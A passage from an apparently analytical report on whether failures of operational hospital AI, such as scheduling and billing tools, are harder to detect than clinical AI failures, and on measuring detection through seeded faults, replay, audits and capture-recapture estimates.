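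A rise in billing after a hospital installs coding software does not prove that the bills are wrong. Suppose the share of visits billed at a higher rate rises from 40 to 50 percent. The software may be adding charges for care that nobody gave, or it may be picking up work that busy doctors used to leave out of their notes. The patients may also have become sicker. Revenue and the insurer's estimate of extra costs rise in all three cases, so neither figure can be used to tell them apart.

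To find out, the hospital could take a random sample of charts from before and after the change and have independent coders code them without seeing the original codes. The software has corrected an error if the old bills were mostly too low, and created one if the new bills are mostly too high. At least two coders should code each chart, because coders often disagree. They would also have to check that the notes are accurate, because an AI scribe that records an examination nobody performed will make an inflated bill look justified.

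Evidence of this quality is scarce. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues found mostly studies of past records and single institutions, and no prospective test of AI-assisted coding across several insurers. They also report that performance declines on less common codes. This decline might not show in an overall accuracy figure, since rare codes contribute little to it.

### Outside the reporting rules

Parma's scheduling model is not a medical device, so it does not need the CE marking that European law requires for devices. Davenport and Glaser (2022), in *Factors governing the adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare providers*, make the same point about administrative AI in general and treat it as an advantage, because hospitals can adopt such tools faster. But device reporting, which has serious limits, does not apply either. Hospital safety systems usually accept reports of a missed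 diagnosis but have no obvious place to report a schedule that keeps assigning the wrong shifts.

Other channels, such as union grievances, partly fill the gap. At Barker's psychiatric centre, a union of about 500 nurses filed a grievance over Timpani, and the dispute will probably go to arbitration. Few users of a sepsis model have a comparable way to force their employer to respond. But the grievance is about whether HCA honours nurses' scheduling preferences, so an arbitrator could rule on it without examining whether patients received late care. National Nurses United also says HCA has rejected its requests for information about the technology.

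The lack of device regulation for scheduling and billing AI may matter less than it seems. Clinical AI devices have a reporting system, but Ren and colleagues found reports for only 52 of 903 devices. Extending that system to scheduling and billing would probably produce reports for similarly few tools.

### Unawareness of the model

The patients in the no-show example and in Obermeyer's study could not have complained about the models, because they didn't know about them. Staff may not know about a model either. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* reports that a union accuses the Montefiore hospital system of using Datavant software to replace nurses who reviewed insurance claims. Montefiore denies this. A spokesperson described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork, but did not say whether it uses AI.

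Staff may know that a system exists and still be unable to challenge it. Michael Kennedy, an intensive care nurse in San Diego and another member of National Nurses United, describes one such system in *I’m a neurology ICU nurse*, as told to the journalist Isobel Cockerell. His hospital gave each patient a score that affected staffing. Nurses could not use it to argue that a very sick patient needed a nurse's full attention because, he says, it was "a seemingly random score that nobody understood". Nurses who think a ward is understaffed can still say so, but they cannot easily show that the score is wrong.

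Clinical systems have this problem too, because whether people know about a model depends mostly on whether the hospital tells them. Patients rarely know that a model has estimated their risk of sepsis, and the London patient learned of the tool that had wrongly recorded him as having diabetes only because someone had labelled the entry. HCA's nurses, by contrast, know Timpani by name and have its app on their phones.

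### The case that administrative errors matter less

Davenport and Glaser argue that errors by administrative AI are "much less problematic" than errors that affect a patient. If they are right, it makes sense to monitor operational systems less closely, because hospitals have limited money for monitoring and a wrong billing code does not physically harm a patient. Many administrative errors are also reversible, such as an overpayment that an insurer can recover, whereas a missed stroke can cause permanent harm.

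Finance and queue data quickly expose administrative failures that are large and abrupt. If billing software stops sending claims, income falls, and if a scheduling system books nobody for a day, the waiting room is empty that day. Hospitals count money and appointments every day but have no equally complete count of missed diagnoses, so in this respect operational failures should be easier to see than clinical ones.

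Both arguments are weaker for failures that improve the figures managers care about. In the no-show example, the clinic saw more patients when its model got worse. Overbilling raises revenue, and an understaffed shift lowers costs. The opposite errors would show up much sooner in queue and finance data.

The distinction between administrative errors and errors that affect patients is also less clear than Davenport and Glaser suggest. A schedule determines who is at the bedside, and if Retzloff's account is right, a poor mix of experience on one shift delayed care for the sickest patients on the unit. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied kept sick people out of a programme designed to help them, even though it gave nobody a wrong diagnosis.

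Monitoring a low-stakes scheduling tool need not take much work, either. Someone at the imaginary clinic could compare predicted and actual attendance once a month, without a committee or a statistical dashboard. This would take a few minutes and would have revealed the failure.

### Obstacles that hospitals could remove

Most of the seven reasons failures may be hard to see come at least partly from how hospitals choose to run and measure these systems, which hospitals can change. They have less control over any difficulty that comes from the operational work itself.

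| Reason | Part that comes with operational work | Part that hospitals could change |
|---|---|---|
| No professional checks each output | Some outputs, such as bills, are too numerous to read | Local managers could review schedules and have the power to change them |
| Nobody ran the alternative | Staffing and allocation decisions have no single correct answer | Hospitals could introduce systems in stages, or alternate schedules |
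| Harm is small and widely spread | Most single errors are too minor to report | Staff could add up harms by patient group and look beyond the average |
| Demand or shortages get the blame | Both change for many reasons at once | Hospitals could keep old schedules and compare sites |
| Success means money or throughput | Saving money is often the purpose of the tool | Managers could also track waits, short-staffed shifts and overbilling |
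| Reporting rules rarely apply | None | Safety systems could accept operational failures |
| People do not know about the model | None | Hospitals could tell staff and patients |

The obstacles in the second and third rows are the hardest to overcome. Even a hospital with excellent records cannot observe how a shift would have gone under another schedule, and patients seldom file a report over a lost half hour. The obstacles in the last two rows are mostly matters of policy.

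Clinical systems share many of these obstacles. Boston's lead-test alert failed for 850 days without a complaint, because nobody saw anything to object to when the reminder didn't appear. At HCA, nurses complained about their schedules openly and repeatedly. So whether a system is clinical or operational is only a rough guide to how visible its failures are. It seems to matter more whether someone left worse off can see the output, compare it with what they should have received, and reach a person who can change it. The nurses could do the first two, while the patients whom the care-management algorithm passed over could do none of the three.

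This evidence supports the hypothesis that operational failures are harder to see. The hypothesis is most convincing for billing and for systems that allocate appointments or extra care, where errors can improve the hospital's figures and the people affected see only their own case. It is least convincing for bed forecasts, which staff can check the next day, and for staff schedules, which the people on them read closely. The support comes from individual cases and reasoning about incentives, not from detection rates measured in the same way for operational and clinical systems. Cases are a poor substitute for those rates because they leave out the operational failures that nobody noticed, which would decide the question.

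## How to measure whether failures are visible

To settle whether operational failures are harder to see than clinical ones, hospitals would have to measure what share of each kind staff notice. This is difficult because it requires estimating how many failures nobody noticed. Biologists have had to solve the same problem to estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all, and airports to estimate how many weapons their screeners would miss.

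### Seven measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share detected | Detected failures divided by all failures | Nobody knows the total without estimating it |
| Share found by each route | Failures found by staff reports, for example, divided by all failures | Two routes can find the same failure, so the shares don't simply add up |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of a failure to its detection | It leaves out failures that are still undetected |
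| People or decisions affected | Number who received a wrong output before detection | A busy system reaches more people in a day |
| False alarms | Alarms per month with no failure behind them | A monitor that never raises an alarm gets a perfect score |
| Time to attribution | Time from detection until someone identifies the cause | A quick but wrong answer looks good |
| Time to action | Time from detection until the hospital repairs or stops the system | A minor edit can count as action |

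*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes a similar set of measures for AI in general and adds the share of unsafe actions that are stopped before they have any effect.

The share of failures detected within a set period, such as 30 days, is a less misleading measure of detection delay than the median, because it counts the failures that nobody has found. Suppose a hospital has ten failures. It detects six of them, after 2, 5, 9, 11, 20 and 60 days, and the other four are still running. The median delay for the six is 10 days, but half of the ten failures were still undetected after 20 days. The share detected within 30 days is 50 percent.

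The number of incident reports is not on the list because a low number can mean either that little goes wrong or that staff don't notice or report failures. When the HHS Office of Inspector General asked hospitals why they had not recorded harm events, many answered that staff did not consider the events to be harm, or that recording them was not standard practice.

A rise in recorded harm events is just as ambiguous. According to TechTarget, hospitals missed 86 percent of harm events in the inspector general's 2012 report and 49 percent in the 2025 report. That improvement could have more than tripled the number of recorded events even if the amount of harm had stayed the same.

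### Seeded faults in hospital ordering software

Seeded faults solve the problem of the unknown total, because the tester knows how many there are and when each began. If a hospital detects 12 of 20 seeded faults, it has detected 60 percent, though with so few faults the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 81 percent. In a drill, staff who detect a fault must then report it, trace it and decide what to do, while an observer times each step.

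Many US hospitals already take one such test. The Leapfrog Group, which surveys hospitals on safety, uses it to check whether drug-ordering software warns doctors about dangerous orders. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A hospital enters fictitious patients into its own EHR, with diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results. A clinician then orders drugs for them and records every warning. Almost all the unsafe orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The score is the percentage of unsafe orders that trigger a correct warning.

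The average score rose from 53.9 percent in 2009 to 65.6 percent in 2018. In 2018 the software caught 98.4 percent of orders for drugs to which the patient was allergic, but only 33.2 percent of orders for drugs that were dangerous given the patient's diagnosis. Hospitals chose whether to take part, so the national average may have been lower.

In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) used the same test to compare Medi-Span, a database of drug rules that hospitals connect to their EHR, with its installed versions. With every alert switched on, Medi-Span scored 94 percent. Hospitals that used it averaged 65.7 percent in 2018, with individual scores ranging from 24 to 100 percent. In 2024, 16 hospitals in one health system scored between 26 and 89 percent, although they had the same EHR and database vendors. A vendor's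 own test results are evidently a poor guide to how the software will perform in a particular hospital. Co and colleagues, two of whom work for Medi-Span's maker, recommend testing AI for medication orders in the same way at least once a year.

The 94 percent is not a sensible target, because a hospital that switched on every alert would overwhelm its doctors with warnings, and the test does not measure whether doctors heed them. The current standard in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) requires software to catch at least 60 percent of common serious prescribing errors, so a hospital can pass while its software misses 40 percent of them. The share of hospitals meeting Leapfrog's ordering standard rose from 66 percent in 2018 to 90 percent in 2025, according to TechTarget.

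Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which each five-point increase in a hospital's score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. This is a correlation, and hospitals with better alerts probably do other things better too. The difference is also suspiciously large. At that rate, the national improvement between 2009 and 2018 would have prevented more than nine injuries per 100 admissions.

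### False weapons in airport baggage

Leapfrog's test uses fictitious patients, but airports test screeners during live work. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of a small share of bags and records whether the screener notices. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the software added the image. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without it.

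In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of data from one European airport, where 728 screeners saw 1.2 million false images. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more false images also caught more real items. Overall, though, screeners caught only 79 percent of the real items, a lower share than of the false images, some of which look artificial. If a hospital's seeded errors are easier to spot than its real ones, its measured detection rate will overstate the share of real errors that staff catch.

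Judging one person takes many seeded errors. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener before 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences in skill. By the end of the study they needed 189, because most screeners scored so high that their results differed little. The screeners may have become more skilled, or learned to recognise the images. A doctor who received one seeded error a week would take about two years to reach 100. Hospitals should therefore use seeded errors to assess a department or workflow, not individual doctors, and replace the errors regularly.

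Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched displays of Ls for a T, which was present in one display out of ten. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that all contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a further experiment, students searched for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. If this holds for clinicians, staff at a hospital that seeds wrong drug names will get better at catching them, but perhaps no better at catching omissions. The improvement is useful, but the measured detection rate would not apply to omissions or to months without seeding.

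### Replaying past failures

Replay tests a monitor without risk to patients. The team takes stored data from a period that includes a known failure, runs them through the current monitor in their original order, and counts the days until an alarm. Mayo's team, for instance, could replay the weeks around the laboratory's change of troponin code. The team should also replay periods with no known failure to count false alarms. In every replay, it should release each label only on the date it originally arrived. Otherwise, a sepsis diagnosis that took two weeks to arrive will be available to the monitor on the first day.

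The main weakness of replay is that it can only test failures that somebody has already found. The team may even have built the monitor in response to the failure being replayed, in which case the monitor should be expected to catch it. Replaying failures from another hospital, or ones discovered after the team set its alarm limits, is a harder and fairer test. Replay also requires stored inputs and outputs, which the hospital may have deleted. It tests only automatic detection, not whether an analyst would have opened the alert email.

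### Auditing outputs that nobody questioned

A random audit can uncover failures that every other route missed if it includes outputs nobody questioned, but many audits leave those out. *A scoping review of the methodological approaches used in retrospective chart reviews* covers 56 studies that checked hospitals' administrative data on adverse events against patients' charts. In 24 of them, researchers read only charts with a code for an adverse event. Reading only those charts shows how many of the codes were wrong, but not how many adverse events had no code.

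Rare failures are a problem for random audits. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) considers searching some visitors again after they have passed a stadium's security check. Suppose visitors bring 30 banned items and the check catches 70 percent of them. If guards thoroughly search a random tenth of the people who got through, they should find

30 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.9 items,

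which is far too few to estimate the detection rate precisely.

A hospital can better estimate how many errors occur by auditing a larger share of the outputs where it expects them, such as those based on incomplete records, and weighting the results. If it reads half of these outputs and 2 percent of the rest, each error it finds in the first group counts as two and each error in the second counts as 50. The estimate will still be unreliable if it depends on one or two errors that each count as 50.

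### Comparing two detection routes

Biologists developed capture-recapture to count wild animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more. If a quarter of the new catch has marks, they infer that they marked about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for failures. Suppose an audit finds 40 failures, staff reports name 25, and 10 appear in both. Staff reported 10 of the 40 failures that the audit found, or a quarter. If they also reported a quarter of all failures, the 25 they named are a quarter of the total, which is

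40 × 25 / 10 = 100.

| | Staff reported it | Staff did not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit found it | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Audit did not find it | 15 | about 45 | about 60 |
| Total | 25 | about 75 | about 100 |

Together the two routes found 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 failures, so about 45 of the estimated 100 went unseen. The estimated total is imprecise because it depends on only ten matches, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 70 to 150. It also depends on matching the lists correctly. If the team misses three of the ten matches, it will estimate 143 failures instead of 100.

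A more serious problem is that conspicuous failures tend to appear in both lists. Suppose there are 200 failures, 40 of them conspicuous and 160 hidden. The audit and the staff each find 20 of the conspicuous ones, with about 10 in common. Of the hidden ones, the audit finds 20 and staff report 5, with hardly any in common. The audit's total is again 40, the staff's is 25, and about 10 failures are in both lists, so the hospital would again estimate 100 failures, half the true number.

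The hospital can avoid this bias by auditing a random sample of outputs, provided the auditors find every failure in it. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends this approach for counting infections in a community where some people volunteer for testing. The researchers draw the random sample after voluntary testing closes for the day, so that selection cannot affect who volunteers. A hospital could likewise choose its audit sample after collecting the month's reports, and not show those reports to the auditors.

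*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) points out that a random sample gives a valid estimate by itself. If the 40 failures came from a random 40 percent of outputs, the total is 40 / 0.40 = 100. The reports then make the estimate more precise, because the hospital already knows about those 25 failures and only has to estimate the rest:

25 + 30 / 0.40 = 100.

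The estimate's typical error falls only slightly here, but it would have fallen by more than half if staff had reported 80 of the 100 failures.

Staff report failures but not correct outputs. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) deals with this situation, in which only the random sample records negative results as well as positive ones. The auditors must therefore also record the outputs they find correct.

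Health researchers have compared two ways of detecting other kinds of harm. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* did this for drug-induced kidney injuries in France. The researchers' own cohort identified 75 percent of cases, while the national database of voluntary reports identified 6.1 percent. In *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, two teams used different methods to review the same 350 orthopaedic admissions at a Swedish hospital and together found 160 adverse events. Because both teams worked from the same records, neither could find events that nobody had recorded. A chart-based audit of healthcare AI has the same limit, even if it samples charts at random.

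The method cannot produce an estimate when the routes find no events in common, because the formula then requires dividing by zero. Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues (2008), in *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice*, compared five routes, including reports from doctors, a patient survey and a review of random records. They found 68 events, none of which came up in more than one route. The lack of overlap could mean that a huge number of events went unseen, or that each route picks up a different kind of event. When there is no overlap, a hospital should report the results of each route separately and not try to estimate a total.

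### Rating detectability in advance

Before a failure happens, engineers often estimate how visible it will be. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a system could fail and typically scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first.

The detection score is an opinion, and multiplying it makes it look more precise than it is, since a failure with a score of 8 is not necessarily twice as hard to detect as one with a score of 4. Pan and colleagues adapt the analysis to AI without numerical scores. For each type of failure, they name a signal that could reveal it. For example, errors on a fixed set of test cases could reveal drift, and missing citations could reveal invented statements. A named signal is more useful to a hospital than a score, because staff can check whether anyone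 is watching for it. Pan and colleagues offer no evidence that teams are good at predicting which failures will be easy to detect, but a hospital could gather some by deliberately introducing failures that its team considered easy to detect and checking whether anyone detects them.

*Evaluation Blindness* examined 36 real, public AI incidents from many sectors. Of these, 19 (53 percent) were silent, meaning that no alert fired and the problem was found through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure failures such as outages, five days for drift and 30 days for faults in the evaluation process itself. That order is plausible, but the numbers are weak because some types had only four or five incidents, one person judged how detectable each incident was, and the sample could not include incidents that nobody detected.

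The paper's abstract also describes operational failures as 100 percent silent. That figure does not support the claim about scheduling and billing systems, because the paper uses "operational" to refer to gaps such as missing alerts and response plans, and all its examples of that type are synthetic.

Its most useful idea for hospitals is the distinction between failures that existing data could reveal and those it could not. The failure of Boston's lead-test alert was the first kind because a graph of daily alerts was enough to expose it. If a model misses patients who are never tested for the disease, the hospital has to collect new data to detect the failure.

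### Safety limits, cost and gaming

A seeded fault must never be able to reach a patient. For an AI scribe, the software could insert an error into a draft note, then reveal and remove it when the doctor tries to sign. This is still unsafe if the doctor might act on the draft before signing, for example by reading a dose from it to the patient. The hospital also needs a way to stop the exercise immediately, a log of every seeded fault, and a check afterwards that none remains in the records.

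Silent failures are the most dangerous to introduce deliberately, because the obvious method is to suppress real alerts. A hospital should not hide a sepsis warning to test whether a nurse notices that it is missing. Testing operational systems also requires caution, since a deliberately bad staffing plan could leave an intensive care unit short of nurses. Hospitals should test such faults in a copy of the system, a simulation or a replay.

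The methods differ greatly in how much work they require. Most hospitals finish Leapfrog's test in two to three hours, and a replay mainly takes an analyst's time. Audits take a lot of time. If the audit in the worked example covered 4,000 of 10,000 outputs and each took five minutes to read, it would take 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work. A small hospital could start with one drill every few months, in which someone interrupts the data feed to a copy of a model and waits to see who reports the problem.

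Once managers have to meet a target on any of these measures, they will have an incentive to game it. A hospital can raise the share of failures it detects by defining failure narrowly or by seeding only obvious faults. It can shorten its time to attribution by blaming the user. A monitoring team can detect every failure by setting its alarms to go off constantly.

Leapfrog's test has defences against some of this. It includes safe orders that should not trigger a warning, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals whose software warns about too many of them or that take longer than six hours to finish the test. Co and colleagues report that each hospital gets a slightly different, randomly generated version. A hospital that measures its own AI could likewise set its definitions in advance, have an outsider choose the faults, and always report false alarms alongside the share of faults detected.

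### A fair comparison of clinical and operational systems

Hospitals can't determine whether failures of operational systems are visible by comparing numbers of incident reports. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use self-driving cars to show why. California required companies to report each time a test car left autonomous mode, but the companies drove in different places and conditions, so the counts don't show whose cars are safer. Lin and colleagues list five things that must match before operational data can support a comparison. Their paper is conceptual, but the list works well as a plan for a study.

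| What must match | Choice in a hospital study |
|---|---|
| The measure and the claim | Count seeded faults detected, not incident reports filed |
| The opportunity to fail | Give both systems the same number of faults, each affecting a similar share of outputs |
| The setting | Test both systems in the same hospitals over the same months |
| The way events are recorded | Use one definition of detection and one log |
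| Control of the evidence | Have outside researchers choose the faults and publish their methods |

Imagine 12 hospitals that each contribute one clinical and one operational system, such as a sepsis model and a no-show model, or an imaging tool and a bed forecast. Using several pairs matters because one unusually good sepsis dashboard should not decide the result. Researchers introduce six faults into a copy of each system, in random order and on random dates:

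- a complete outage
- a missing input
- data that stop updating
- predictions that are a fifth too high
- errors confined to one group of people
- outputs that fail to appear for some cases

Staff know that drills will happen but not when. The researchers record who detects each fault within 30 days, by what route, and how long it takes to trace the fault to its cause and act on it. They also record how many outputs the system produced before the fault was detected, since people have many more chances to notice a fault in a model that scores patients every hour than in a weekly staffing plan.

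This gives 72 faults for each type of system. If hospitals detected 60 percent of the clinical faults and 35 percent of the operational ones, about 61 of each would be enough to show the difference with the usual statistical power. That assumes each detection is independent, but a hospital that misses one fault is likely to miss the next, so more hospitals would be better.

The researchers should then repeat the study with equal monitoring. In the first round, each hospital monitors its systems as it normally does. In the second, clinical and operational systems all get the same kind of dashboard, the same reporting form and a named owner. If the gap between the two types disappears, hospitals had been paying less attention to the operational systems. If it remains, the operational work itself is probably harder to check.

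A serious drawback of using a copy is that nobody has to work the schedules in it, and HCA's nurses noticed problems with their schedules because they had to work them. Researchers could partly make up for this by showing nurses a faulty draft and restoring the correct version before the schedule takes effect, but patients in a waiting room can't take part in the same way. The study would therefore underestimate how often people who live with the results detect failures, so researchers would also need to audit real failures at the same hospitals and compare them with staff reports and patients' complaints.
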